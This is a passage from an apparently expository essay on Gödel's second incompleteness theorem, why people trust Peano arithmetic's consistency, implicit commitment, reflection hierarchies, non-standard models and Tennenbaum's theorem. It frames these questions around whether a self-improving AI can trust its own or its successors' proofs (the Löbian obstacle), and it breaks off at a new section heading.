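Even if the theorem were false and somebody had derived Con(PA) from the axioms of PA, the proof could not make PA's consistency more likely. An inconsistent PA proves every sentence, so the proof is certain to exist if PA is inconsistent, and it cannot be more likely than that if PA is consistent. People who trusted PA already believed the conclusion, and people who suspected that PA is inconsistent would have expected the proof to exist. Willard's theories do prove their own consistency, in one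 line from an axiom, but the reason to believe them consistent is the long proof he gave from outside those theories.

This argument concerns only the existence of a proof, and a particular proof can be worth more than that. The finitary proof that Hilbert hoped for would have persuaded people who doubted the rest of arithmetic, but Gödel's theorem ruled it out.

Artemov replies that the objection leaves out the contentual proof, which fails if the theory is inconsistent. He also argues that an explicit selector proof is a gain because trusting PA's consistency now means verifying one finite certificate, by hand or with an independent proof checker, instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

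However, PA with the added axiom 0=1 has such a certificate too, so anyone who relies on one still has to accept the infinitely many axioms that the selected proofs use. An explicit argument still shows exactly which assumptions it needs, which helps someone who accepts PA but thought that believing in its consistency required set theory.

### Why people believe that PA is consistent

The most direct reason to believe PA consistent is that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and its rules preserve truth. This argument goes slightly beyond PA, because it uses induction for the property "every line of the proof so far is true", which no formula of PA expresses. Someone who accepts induction for every formula of PA is unlikely to object to using it for this property too, but the argument doesn't help someone who doubts induction for complicated formulas, because it assumes that those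 induction axioms are true.

Experience is another reason to trust PA. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* presents this trust as a generalisation from the fact that everything PA has proved so far has turned out true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, illustrates the limit of this evidence with Rohit Parikh's idea of "almost consistent" theories. Such a theory may be inconsistent, but every proof of a contradiction in it is too long for anyone to carry out. Experience could never show that PA is not one of these theories. This might not matter for a machine whose proofs are all of practical length, since Brauer notes that any reasoning one could actually do in such a theory may be perfectly reliable.

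Gerhard Gentzen, a member of Hilbert's school, gave a mathematical reason in 1936. His proof uses the ordinals below one called ε₀. Let ω be the first ordinal after all the ordinary numbers. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name built from 0, addition and powers of ω, such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 7, and ε₀ is the first ordinal above all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The proof has four steps:

1. Each derivation in PA receives an ordinal below ε₀, which one can calculate from its structure.
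2. A mechanical procedure turns any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal.
3. A single derivation of a contradiction would therefore start an endless descending sequence of ordinals.
4. No descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is endless, so there is no such derivation.

The first three steps need only calculations with finite expressions and induction for checkable properties, which is much less than PA allows. The fourth is a stronger principle. PA can prove this principle for the ordinals below ω, below ω^ω, and below each later member of that sequence, but by Gödel's theorem not for all the ordinals below ε₀ at once.

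Small cases show why people find the principle convincing. A descent from ω has to drop to some ordinary number, perhaps a million, and then has at most a million steps left. A descent from ω² drops to something of the form ω·n + m. The m can fall at most m times before n has to fall. Each time n falls, m can be replaced by any number, however large, but n can fall at most n times. The same kind of reasoning covers higher powers. It also explains why every hydra dies, since one can assign each hydra an ordinal below ε₀ that falls whenever the player cuts off a head.

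Gentzen's assumptions combine a longer induction than PA's with simpler properties, so overall they are neither stronger nor weaker than PA. Someone who doubts induction for complicated formulas but accepts the principle about descents therefore has a reason to believe PA consistent. Unlike a consistency proof in PA, Gentzen's proof would not automatically exist if PA were inconsistent. Logicians still disagree about whether the proof meets Hilbert's demand, because the principle goes beyond what he counted as finitary in practice.

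### What accepting a theory commits one to

Perhaps a reasoner who accepts PA needs no separate ground for Con(PA). The philosopher Walter Dean gave the name "implicit commitment thesis" to the claim that anyone who accepts a theory T is thereby committed to certain statements that T does not prove, such as Con(T) or the soundness schema for T. It would be odd to rely on PA's axioms while refusing to believe what follows from them.

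Brauer turns this thought into an argument about certainty. He calls a claim mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and gives the axioms of Robinson arithmetic as an example. Suppose somebody is certain of the axioms of T but has grounds for doubting □P → P. Then there is a plausible scenario in which P follows from the axioms but is false. In that scenario at least one axiom must also be false, so there are grounds for doubting the axioms, which contradicts the assumption.

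The argument depends on which scenarios count as plausible. Brauer has to exclude the models of PA in which Con(PA) is false. Most people would also exclude them, because the "proof" of 0=1 in such a model has a non-standard code, but they rely on an understanding of "finite" that PA does not express.

Another derivation avoids talk of certainty. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, use two principles. The first, invariance, implies that two lists of axioms carry the same commitments if a fast program can convert proofs from either list into proofs from the other and a weak theory can verify this. The other concerns generality: if a weak theory can verify that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, the general statement is a commitment. Applied to PA, they give the soundness schema:

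1. By explicit reflection, PA proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P" for each number n.
2. Adding all these sentences as axioms therefore yields no new theorems, and by invariance it yields no new commitments.
3. In the enlarged list every instance is an axiom, so the general statement "for every x, if x codes a proof of P, then P" is a commitment.
4. This statement is equivalent to □P → P.

The same steps work for a formula φ(x) and yield a stronger, uniform version of the schema, ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)). It lets one conclude ∀x φ(x) from ∀x □φ(x), the step Weaver's machine could not take.

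The derivation depends mainly on step 3. A reasoner confined to PA can prove every instance but not the general statement, and under the principle of generality it is committed to the general statement anyway. The derivation does not explain why a reasoner should move from the instances to the general claim. It also does not require the theory to be sound, so it applies equally to PA + ¬Con(PA). That theory is consistent but proves the negation of its own consistency sentence, so anyone who accepted it would be committed to a contradiction.

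### Sequences of stronger theories

If accepting PA commits a reasoner to Con(PA), the reasoner can add it as an axiom, accept the new theory, and repeat the process. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, using consistency sentences and the soundness schema, and Solomon Feferman developed them further from the late 1950s. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). The sentences that the first three steps add amount to the following:

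- Con(T₀), or ¬□(0=1): PA does not prove 0=1.
- Con(T₁), or ¬□□(0=1): PA does not prove that PA proves 0=1.
- Con(T₂), or ¬□□□(0=1): PA does not prove that PA proves that PA proves 0=1.

□ means provability in PA throughout. A machine that uses T₁ can act on a report that PA proves its valve program safe, because consistency is enough for such claims. But T₁ does not prove Con(T₁), so the machine cannot justify acting on the same report from an assistant that uses T₁. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory, T_ω, does not end the process. A program can still list the axioms of T_ω, so Gödel's theorem applies to T_ω, and the next step is T_ω + Con(T_ω).

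Adding the uniform soundness schema makes each step much larger. PA together with this schema for PA proves by induction that every Tₙ is consistent. Taking 0=1 for φ in the schema shows that T₀ is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, then PA refutes Con(Tₙ), so by the schema Tₙ is inconsistent too. The schema also yields Gentzen's principle, since PA proves that PA proves the principle for each ordinal below ε₀. But the enlarged theory does not prove its own uniform soundness schema.

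Continuing past T_ω requires describing infinite ordinals to a program, and the description can hide information. Turing showed that for every true universal sentence with checkable instances, some description of the ordinal ω+1 leads to a theory that proves the sentence. But to know that the description really describes ω+1, one must already know that the sentence is true, so one learns nothing new from the sequence.

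Feferman's later sequences therefore allow a step only when an earlier theory has proved that its ordinal is genuine. How far they reach depends on what each step adds. With the resources Feferman considered, including truth predicates, they stop yielding new theorems at the ordinal Γ₀, as *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) recounts. This ordinal is far larger than ε₀. Someone outside the sequence can collect everything it proves into one theory and believe that theory consistent, but a reasoner who follows the rule never comes to believe this.

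### Whether acceptance carries the commitment

Dean objects that some views of mathematics justify a theory without justifying anything stronger. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. Examples of such views are finitism as William Tait describes it and Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA has a privileged place among theories of arithmetic. Colclough (2024) explains that the implicit commitment thesis is false if one may rationally accept T without accepting anything that T does not prove.

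Brauer answers that his version of the thesis applies only to people who can recognise a description of T's axioms as a list of statements they accept. It does not cover the finitist, who accepts each piece of finitary reasoning but cannot recognise such a description of the whole. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the thesis in its most general form, and defends a slightly weaker version. The machine M is in some ways like the finitist. It acts on each theorem it proves, and its program contains a description of its axioms, but PA gives it no way to conclude that whatever follows from axioms fitting that description is true.

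In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue that a person who uses a theory only as an instrument still takes on some commitments, but weaker ones than a person who accepts it as a foundation.

Halbach (2026) makes a more general attack in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, arguing that the thesis can commit people to contradictions even when they start from a reasonable theory. He adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. By the new axioms, ¬P is true exactly when P is not, a conjunction is true exactly when both parts are, and a universal sentence is true exactly when all its instances are. The resulting theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not, and it proves that the laws of logic are true.

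We can extend this theory by adding the statement that everything it proves is true, then extend the result in the same way, and so on. After any finite number of steps, all the arithmetical theorems are still true. But for some formula A, the union of these theories proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves that A fails for some number. Extending the union in the same way gives an inconsistent theory, which proves every sentence. So if commitments could be iterated in this way, anyone who accepted the original theory would have been committed to every sentence from the start.

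This example and a related one of Halbach's both depend on unusual truth predicates. The related one uses a hierarchy of them with no lowest level, much like the inconsistent chain of theories that each prove the next one sound. He is still looking for natural examples that involve only the soundness schema, and he allows that one could call his starting theories unreasonable. The danger of a contradiction is therefore remote for PA.

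But his diagnosis also applies to PA. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion", because people who move from PA to Con(PA) first assume a structure that satisfies the axioms, or a theory of truth, then piece together an informal proof of soundness and forget the extra assumptions. This fits the reasons people give for believing PA consistent, all of which go beyond PA. So giving M the axioms of PA does not give it the designers' reasons for trusting them. The designers would have to add those reasons separately, and M would then have a stronger theory whose consistency it could not prove.

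### Whether humans can see their own consistency

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, from 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, argued that humans are not limited in this way, and hence that the mind is not a machine. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a theory T proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that a human mathematician can come to know.
2. T is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove Con(T).
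3. The mathematician can see that T is consistent, and so knows Con(T).
4. The mathematician therefore knows something that T does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes what it needs to show. Gödel's proof shows that if T is consistent, the Gödel sentence is true, but T proves this conditional as well. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician needs to know that T is consistent, and a theory that captured all of human mathematical reasoning might be far too complicated for anyone to judge. People have also misjudged simpler theories. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them, and Halbach points out that logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes from April 2026,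 treats refuting Penrose's argument as something readers should be able to do by the end of the chapter.

The mathematician might instead try to establish step 3 by arguing, "T proves only what I know, and what I know is true, so T is consistent." This requires knowing that T is the right theory. Brauer derives from his version of the commitment thesis that nobody can be mathematically certain that a given computable list of axioms yields exactly the mathematically certain sentences. Anyone certain of this would also be certain that the list is consistent, which the axioms do not prove. Such a list might still exist, so a human could reason exactly as some machine does without being able to know which machine.

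Artemov attacks a different part of the argument. He claims that machines can verify their own consistency, because Con(T) is stronger than consistency. This claim is disputed, and the standard reply does not depend on it.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) make a similar argument but state the assumption explicitly. They call an AI system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may always decline to answer, and they define trust as the assumption that the system is accurate. They prove that a human can easily and provably solve some problems that an accurate and trusted system cannot. The human has this advantage because they are allowed to assume that the system is accurate. The theorem does not show that humans have any special way of finding out whether it is.

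### Trust without a proof

In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a post from August 2008, Yudkowsky concludes that a reasoner should not look for trust in itself at all. He compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first adds the numbers and displays 5. The second is built to work out what it will itself display, so if it displays 54, it is correct. A third calculator could work out what the first displays, perhaps by simulating its circuits, and would reliably get 5.

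PA with the soundness schema for PA resembles the third calculator, because it relies on a fixed system that people already have reason to trust. A theory that includes the soundness schema for itself resembles the second, and is inconsistent. Yudkowsky advises trusting a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, never merely because one thinks it. He admits that people can always ask why they should trust the rules, and that his own reason for relying on induction, that it has worked so far, is itself inductive.

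*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the same forum, proposes that agents should hold the missing belief without proving it. A formal logic consists of symbols and rules, and its conclusions are about the world only under some interpretation of the symbols. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may correctly derive that a king cannot reach a certain square in one move, and the king may then castle to that square. No derivation from the program's own rules could rule out such errors. Any agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore already believe that the reasoning is sound under its interpretation. The agent should hold this belief with less than certainty, test it, and change the logic, the interpretation or the belief when a prediction fails. Because the belief is about the logic, it also covers proofs from other agents that use the same logic.

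A critic in the comments on the post asks what such an agent would do differently. If the agent believes that the logic L is sound, its beliefs form a stronger system, L plus the soundness of L. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it still cannot trust itself. If it instead believes that L together with this very belief is sound, Löb's theorem makes its system inconsistent. The author replies that a successor does not need the extra belief, because the agent that builds it only has to trust the successor's proofs in L.

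That reply works for one handover, because a builder that believes L is sound can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in L. But this successor needs the same belief to build another like itself, so the problem of the chain of weaker successors returns. The chess example also concerns a different kind of error. The program can discover that it doesn't know about castling by watching games, but no observation will ever reveal a "proof" whose code is non-standard.

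An informal belief may also provide too little confidence. Suppose that a computer emulation of a careful human tries to become much more intelligent through a billion small changes to itself, while keeping its values. To keep the total risk of a serious mistake below 1%, the average risk per change must be below one in a hundred billion. Ordinary judgement about complicated software is nowhere near that reliable, so the emulation would either make a serious mistake or stop long before the billionth change. Formal proofs are the most obvious way to reach the required confidence.

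One can accept this and still think that informal trust is enough for the axioms, since every version shares them and doubt about them does not accumulate from one version to the next. If each change comes with its own proof about the new code, the designers need informal confidence only in PA and in the proof checker. But the first version cannot examine the code of the millionth, so to approve its immediate successor it needs the general argument that its designers can give from their informal trust in PA. If it must prove its conclusions in PA, the Löbian obstacle prevents it from using that trust as a premise.

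## Whether self-verification requires the standard model

People who trust PA usually do so because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. A machine that reasons in PA has only the axioms and the rules, which also fit many other models. Whether this stops the machine from verifying its own proofs, or a successor's, depends on three separate questions:

- Must the proofs have standard codes?
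- Must the machine's theory have a standard model, meaning that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers?
- Must the machine be able to single out the standard model from all the others?

Every proof has a standard code, because a proof is a finite list of finite formulas. As Artemov stresses, this includes any proof the machine has, so non-standard codes cause trouble only when the machine has only □P, and no explicit proof of P. Whether the theory needs a standard model depends on what kind of claim it proves.

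### Claims that something never happens

A theory can lack a standard model and still be right whenever it proves that something never happens. Let F be a checkable property, one that a finite computation can confirm or rule out for any given number. Let S be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic. If S proves "no number has F", then no ordinary number has F. Picollo and Waxman (2024), in *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax*, give the argument for theories that extend PA:

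1. Suppose S proves that no number has F, but some ordinary number n does have F.
2. A finite computation shows that n has F. S can reproduce any such computation, so S proves F(n).
3. S also proves ¬F(n), because this follows from "no number has F".
4. So S is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument doesn't mention any model of S. In effect, it shows how to construct a contradiction in S from the counterexample and the faulty proof.

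Con(T) is a claim of this kind, with "codes a proof of 0=1 in T" as the property F. So if a consistent theory S proves Con(T), then T is consistent, whether or not S has a standard model. For example, let S be PA + Con(PA) together with the axiom that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S is consistent if PA + Con(PA) is. The last axiom is false of the ordinary numbers, so S has no standard model, but S still proves Con(PA), which is true.

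When T is S itself, the result is empty, because its premise and its conclusion are both that S is consistent. As with Willard's systems, anyone who doubts that S is consistent needs a reason from outside S to believe it, whether or not S has a standard model.

Some theories lack a standard model for a harmless reason. For example, the compactness construction adds to PA a constant c and axioms that make c larger than every numeral. No ordinary number can be c, but each proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so every theorem that does not mention c is a theorem of PA and is true. Weaver's theory with descending constants also has only non-standard models, and a designer can trust its arithmetic for the same reason.

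### A theory that predicts a contradiction

PA + ¬Con(PA) is a worse case, because it has false theorems about ordinary arithmetic. It is consistent if PA is, and all its models are non-standard. It proves PA inconsistent, since that is its extra axiom. It also proves itself inconsistent, because PA proves that a contradiction that follows from the axioms of PA also follows from any longer list that includes them.

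Picollo and Waxman make a common mistake when they write that if PA is consistent, then PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) are both consistent. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, replies that Gödel's second theorem yields only the consistency of PA + ¬Con(PA), and that the consistency of PA + Con(PA) needs the stronger premise that PA is 1-consistent. The inference fails in general, as the theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so T + Con(T) is inconsistent.

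Suppose a machine that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) must ensure that a reactor's cooling eventually starts. It can start the cooling now, or save energy by leaving the start to a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number that codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, then halts and starts the cooling. The machine proves that the program will halt and start the cooling, so it uses the program to save energy, but the cooling never starts.

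Experience does not correct the machine, because for each ordinary number n, its theory already proves that the search will find nothing in the first n steps. After a million steps, the machine has seen that none of the numbers examined so far codes a proof of 0=1, and it concludes only that the program will halt later. In the theory's models the program does halt, but at a non-standard time, which the machine never reaches. This delay comes from a single false axiom, whereas the similar delay in the procrastination paradox came from the agent's trust in its own future proofs.

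The same machine is reliable about safety. If it proves that the valve never opens under pressure, then the valve never does.

### What other claims require

PA + ¬Con(PA) is not Σ₁-sound (also called 1-consistent). A Σ₁ sentence has the form "there is a number with the checkable property F", and a Σ₁-sound theory proves no false Σ₁ sentences. "This program eventually halts" is a Σ₁ sentence because it means that there is a step t by which the program has halted, and one can check this for any given t.

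Gödel's 1931 proof assumed ω-consistency, which is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula A, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every ordinary number, but also proves that A fails for some number. PA + ¬Con(PA) is ω-inconsistent because it proves of each n that n does not code a proof of 0=1, and also proves that some number does. This is not a contradiction, because there is no specific number for which the theory proves that A fails.

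An ω-consistent theory with basic arithmetic is Σ₁-sound. If it proved a false sentence "some number has F", it would also refute F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on by computation, which would make it ω-inconsistent. But a Σ₁-sound theory can be ω-inconsistent. The theory with the extra name c proves c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on, but also that c equals some number, so it is ω-inconsistent although its arithmetic is sound. An ω-consistent theory can also be unsound. For example, adding to PA the false axiom that PA is ω-inconsistent gives an ω-consistent theory.

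How much a designer has to assume about the machine's theory therefore depends on the form of the claim:

| Form of the claim | Example | Enough to make a proof reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Something never happens | The valve never opens under pressure | Consistency |
| Something happens by a fixed deadline | The cooling routine finishes within a million steps | Consistency |
| Something eventually happens | The cooling routine finishes | Σ₁-soundness |
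| Something eventually happens in every case | The cooling routine finishes from every starting state | Σ₁-soundness |
| Something eventually stops for good | The pump has no more faults after some time | 2-consistency |

Σ₁-soundness covers claims about every starting state because a theory that proves the general claim also proves it for each particular state. It does not cover the claim about the pump, which has the form "there is a time t such that, for every later time, there is no fault", because no single computation can check whether a given t is such a time.

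A deadline can turn a claim that something eventually happens into a claim that something never happens. "From every starting state x, the routine finishes within 2ˣ steps" means that there is no state x from which the routine is still running after 2ˣ steps. If the machine's axioms are consistent, its proof of such a claim is reliable. So designers who are confident only that the axioms are consistent could require a deadline with every claim that a routine will finish. A machine that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) could not meet this requirement for its search, because for each deadline that a numeral names, it proves that the search will miss it.

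A reasoner also needs stronger assumptions to show that PA leaves a sentence undecided. Cheng shows that if a sentence is equivalent in PA to the n-consistency of PA, proving that PA does not refute it requires the (n+1)-consistency of PA. The Paris–Harrington theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, so showing that PA does not refute it requires 2-consistency.

### Axioms for the ordinary numbers alone

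Σ₁-soundness refers to the ordinary numbers, but the machine cannot be given first-order axioms that only the ordinary numbers satisfy. For any list of first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers, even one that contains every true sentence of arithmetic, the compactness construction produces a model that also contains non-standard numbers.

Yudkowsky's post *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains what first-order axioms can exclude. One example is a structure that contains the ordinary numbers and a loop of three further objects, in which B is the successor of A, C of B, and A of C. In this structure x = x + 3 is true of A, B and C but of no ordinary number. PA proves by induction that no number satisfies this formula, so the structure is not a model of PA. PA cannot exclude a chain that extends without end in both directions this way, because no formula is true of exactly the numbers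 in such chains. The post describes first-order formulas as constraints on how a model looks from any one point within it, while the absence of extra chains is a property of the whole model.

Second-order logic has variables for properties as well as for numbers, and can therefore state induction in a single axiom:

∀P (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x′)) → ∀x P(x)).

Here P ranges over all properties of numbers, including those that no formula expresses. One of these is being an ordinary number. Zero has it, and so does the successor of anything that has it, so by the axiom everything has it. Richard Dedekind proved that all models of the second-order axioms have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* gives another example of the added power. A second-order sentence can express that every non-empty set of numbers has a least member, which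 no first-order sentence can.

Since the standard model is the only model of these axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic follows from them, including the sentence that expresses their own consistency. But the machine cannot derive all these consequences. If a program could list them, it would eventually list either P or ¬P for every arithmetical sentence P. The list would be a consistent theory that decides every arithmetical sentence and has axioms a machine can recognise, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. Second-order logic therefore has no complete set of rules that a machine can apply. Whatever sound rules the machine uses, the second theorem still applies, and the machine cannot derive the consistency sentence that its axioms imply.

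The usual rules for second-order logic also permit a reading in which properties are a second sort of object and P ranges over a limited collection of them, provided that the collection contains every property the rules require. The machine's proofs are all still valid, but non-standard models are possible again because the collection may lack the property of being an ordinary number. Yudkowsky presents this objection in a sequel, a dialogue in which one speaker points out that the power of second-order logic depends on "all properties" meaning all of them.

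### The ω-rule

One can keep the axioms and add a rule with infinitely many premises. The ω-rule lets one infer ∀x A(x) from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, with one premise for each ordinary number. For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1, so one use of the rule yields Con(PA). Repeated use yields every true arithmetical sentence, because computation settles the simplest sentences, a true "there is" sentence follows from one of its true instances, and a true "for all" sentence follows by the rule from all of its instances.

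This alone does not exclude non-standard models, because even the set of all true sentences has them. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) strengthen the rule in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_ω₁,ω* by letting the formula A mention a supposed non-standard number. If c is such a number, then c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on are all true, and the rule leads to "c differs from every number". But c is a number, so it would differ from itself, which is impossible. With this version of the rule, PA and Robinson arithmetic each have only one model.

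No machine can complete a proof with infinitely many premises. It could use the rule only by giving a finite argument that all the premises are provable, and that argument is itself a proof in some theory to which Gödel's theorem applies. Stating the rule also requires knowing which numbers are ordinary, because it has a premise for each ordinary number and no others. For a related logic, Baldwin and Brîncuş conclude that the philosophical issue becomes the reliability of infinitely long proofs.

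### Tennenbaum's theorem

Computation might single out the standard model in another way. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that in a countable non-standard model of PA, no program can compute addition, however one labels the model's elements with ordinary numbers. The same is true of multiplication. The standard model is thus the only countable model of PA with computable arithmetic (Hermes and Kirst, 2023, *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*).

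1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let pₙ be the nth prime. Some programs output 0 and halt, some output 1 and halt, and the rest do neither.
2. Choose a non-standard element e. PA proves that for every e there is a number a such that, for each n below e, pₙ divides a exactly when program n outputs 0 within e steps. The model therefore contains such an a.
3. If program n outputs 0, where n is ordinary, it does so after an ordinary number of steps. This is fewer than e, so pₙ divides a. If program n outputs 1, then pₙ does not divide a.
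4. Suppose a program could add elements of the model. It could then find out whether pₙ divides a by searching for an element b and a remainder r below pₙ such that pₙ copies of b plus r make a. PA guarantees that there is exactly one such pair, so the search ends.
5. Now write a program d that applies this test to its own number, and outputs 1 if its prime divides a and 0 if it does not. If d outputs 0, its prime divides a by step 3, so d should have output 1. If d outputs 1, its prime does not divide a, so d should have output 0. Hence no program can add the elements of the model.

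Quinon and Zdanowski, among others, use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people single out the ordinary numbers. They argue in *The Intended Model of Arithmetic* that people learn to add by a computable procedure, so the addition they have in mind must be computable. By the theorem, only the standard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition. This explanation would also suit a machine, since it too adds by a computable procedure.

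Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object that the argument is circular. A function is computable if a program determines its value after a finite number of steps, so someone who doubts that "finite number" has a definite meaning will also doubt that "computable" has one. Button and Smith compare the argument with a simpler one, which relies on the fact that a model is standard if each of its elements has only finitely many predecessors. They argue that Tennenbaum's theorem is no more help than this simpler argument to someone who asks what "finitely many" means.

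One reply is that "computable" refers here to a practical ability to manipulate signs, not to a mathematical definition. But the additions that people or machines actually perform involve only fairly small numbers. Covering all numbers means considering what they could do in principle, given any finite amount of time, which relies on the notion of "finite" again.

Button and Smith do not think the argument is unsound, and they do not side with the sceptic. A sceptic who treats all mathematical language as uninterpreted cannot cite the theorem that PA has many models, because that theorem is itself mathematics. A more careful sceptic can use the theorem only against opponents who accept it, by asking how they refer to one model rather than another. This becomes the question of how anyone refers to abstract objects at all, which Tennenbaum's theorem does not address.

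### Whether there is one standard model

Most mathematicians assume that every arithmetical sentence is definitely true or false, even if nobody can prove which. Solomon Feferman held that the conception of the natural numbers is completely clear and that all arithmetical statements are therefore definite. Cheng quotes the philosopher Peter Koellner, who sees no convincing case for treating rival theories of the natural numbers as equally legitimate.

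Joel David Hamkins disagrees, and in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011) he asks why people are so confident that "and so on" in "1, 2, 3, and so on" describes a unique structure. Dedekind's result depends on which sets of numbers exist, and people understand that much less clearly than the numbers themselves. ZFC proves that there is only one structure of natural numbers, but different models of ZFC can have different structures as their natural numbers. Con(PA) is true in all of these structures because ZFC proves it, but Con(ZFC) can be true in one and false in another. *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection* (2020) makes the same charge of circularity against Dedekind's axioms.

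Hamkins and Yang (2013) go further in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, proving that two models of ZFC can have exactly the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still disagree about whether some sentence is true of those numbers. They conclude that a definite structure does not by itself guarantee definite truths about it. However, the numbers in such models are non-standard, and so is the length of the disputed sentence. The two models agree on every sentence of ordinary length, which includes every sentence a machine could write down. Hamkins and Yang reply that setting the example aside because its numbers are non-standard assumes that "standard" is already definite.

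Picollo and Waxman set out another argument against definite truth, which does not start from set theory. In this argument, nothing physical connects people to numbers, so arithmetical language can get its meaning only from how people use it. If human minds have the limits of computers, a theory with machine-recognisable axioms captures that use. Such a theory leaves some sentences undecided, and nothing else could make those sentences true or false. Warren and Waxman add that being able to check every number in an infinite series of steps would not help to explain definite truth.

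Hilary Putnam and Koellner reply that there is a definite fact about whether anyone can derive a contradiction from PA, so Con(PA), which expresses that no one can, must also be definitely true or false. Jared Warren answers with an imaginary Martian whose arithmetic is PA + ¬Con(PA). If the Martian speaks truly, its word "number" may mean something different from ours, so its ¬Con(PA) need not mean that PA is inconsistent. Picollo and Waxman think this answer succeeds as far as it goes, but they argue that anyone who accepts several true arithmetics must also accept several true theories of what a proof is. They find that position coherent, provided that each theory of proof goes with its own arithmetic.

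They also examine an argument by Charles Parsons that needs no second-order logic. Parsons considers a language containing two copies of PA, α and β, with induction in each copy for every formula of the whole language. He matches the zero of α with the zero of β, and then successors with successors. Induction in α shows that different α-numbers have different partners, and induction in β shows that every β-number has a partner. The copies therefore agree on every arithmetical sentence, so a machine that contains both cannot consistently add Con(PA) to one and ¬Con(PA) to the other. Model polymorphism relies on a similar match between the numbers of a model and those of the logic in which the agent reasons.

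The proof does not carry over to two machines with separate languages. The α-machine can show that its numbers match at least an initial part of the β-machine's numbers. To show that they match all of the β-machine's numbers, it has to apply the β-machine's induction to its own predicate "is an α-number". That assumes the β-machine can form a predicate with the same meaning, which it cannot do if its numbers extend further than the α-machine's.

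Others have tried to show that arithmetical statements are definitely true or false by using notions clearer than "all sets". Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, proves this in a logic of possibility and of plural expressions such as "some things". *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy* (2024) argues that the meaning of "there are infinitely many" can be fixed without anything mysterious, which would let us state that no number has infinitely many predecessors. A doubter can question either starting point, but must then doubt more than arithmetic.

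Cheng takes a middle position and compares theories within a shared language. PA + ¬Con(PA) is a poor choice because it is not Σ₁-sound and adds no strength, since one can translate it into PA so that its theorems become theorems of PA. PA + Con(PA) does add strength. Cheng finds the choice harder for some of the arithmetical sentences that Harvey Friedman has studied, whose proofs require large cardinals, so a reason to accept the sentences is only as good as the reason to believe in those cardinals.

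### Numbers as times

Numbers are abstract objects, but they also count the steps of a machine's programs. Berry argues in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory* that, under mild assumptions, if talk of what is physically possible has a definite meaning, then non-standard interpretations of number words are ruled out. Anyone who accepts that such talk has a definite meaning should then not take non-standard models as a reason to doubt that number words do too.

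Yudkowsky's dialogue on second-order logic makes a similar appeal to physical time. One speaker expects never to see a machine halt when it searches for a contradiction in PA, because only standard times ever arrive. The other replies that this doesn't require second-order logic, since first-order set theory also proves PA consistent. But the first speaker would also expect a search for a contradiction in set theory to run forever, and likewise for each stronger theory that seemed consistent. No single first-order theory accounts for all these expectations, which suggests that the speaker already assumes that time has the structure of the standard natural numbers.

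The speaker thinks an AI should act as if this were so, even though it could never fully describe that structure. One advantage is that the AI could learn induction as a single principle instead of an infinite list of axioms. The speaker is still working out how to build an AI that reasons this way, and says the result might look just like an AI that believes a first-order set theory. This is likely, because any program that derives conclusions by fixed rules also derives them from some list of first-order axioms.

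Such an AI can still check proofs, whoever is right about the standard model. Hamkins and Feferman would agree on the result of any completed computation. If the machine proved that the valve would never open under pressure and somebody then saw it do so, the recipe for "never" claims would turn the record of that event into a contradiction in the machine's theory. The contradiction would be about as long as the proof and the record together, and so short enough to write down. The designers therefore need to believe only that nobody will ever derive a contradiction from the machine's axioms, and can leave open which model is the standard one. They can rely on a promise with a deadline for the same reason.

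Whether a promise without a deadline is true depends on which numbers count as times. Someone who believes in the standard model can say that the claim "the search for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt" is false. Cheng notes that "false" has no fixed meaning here for someone who gives no model a special status. If that person were promised that a reactor's cooling would eventually start, they could complain only that it had not started yet.

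## Whether the theorem applies to AI systems as they are built

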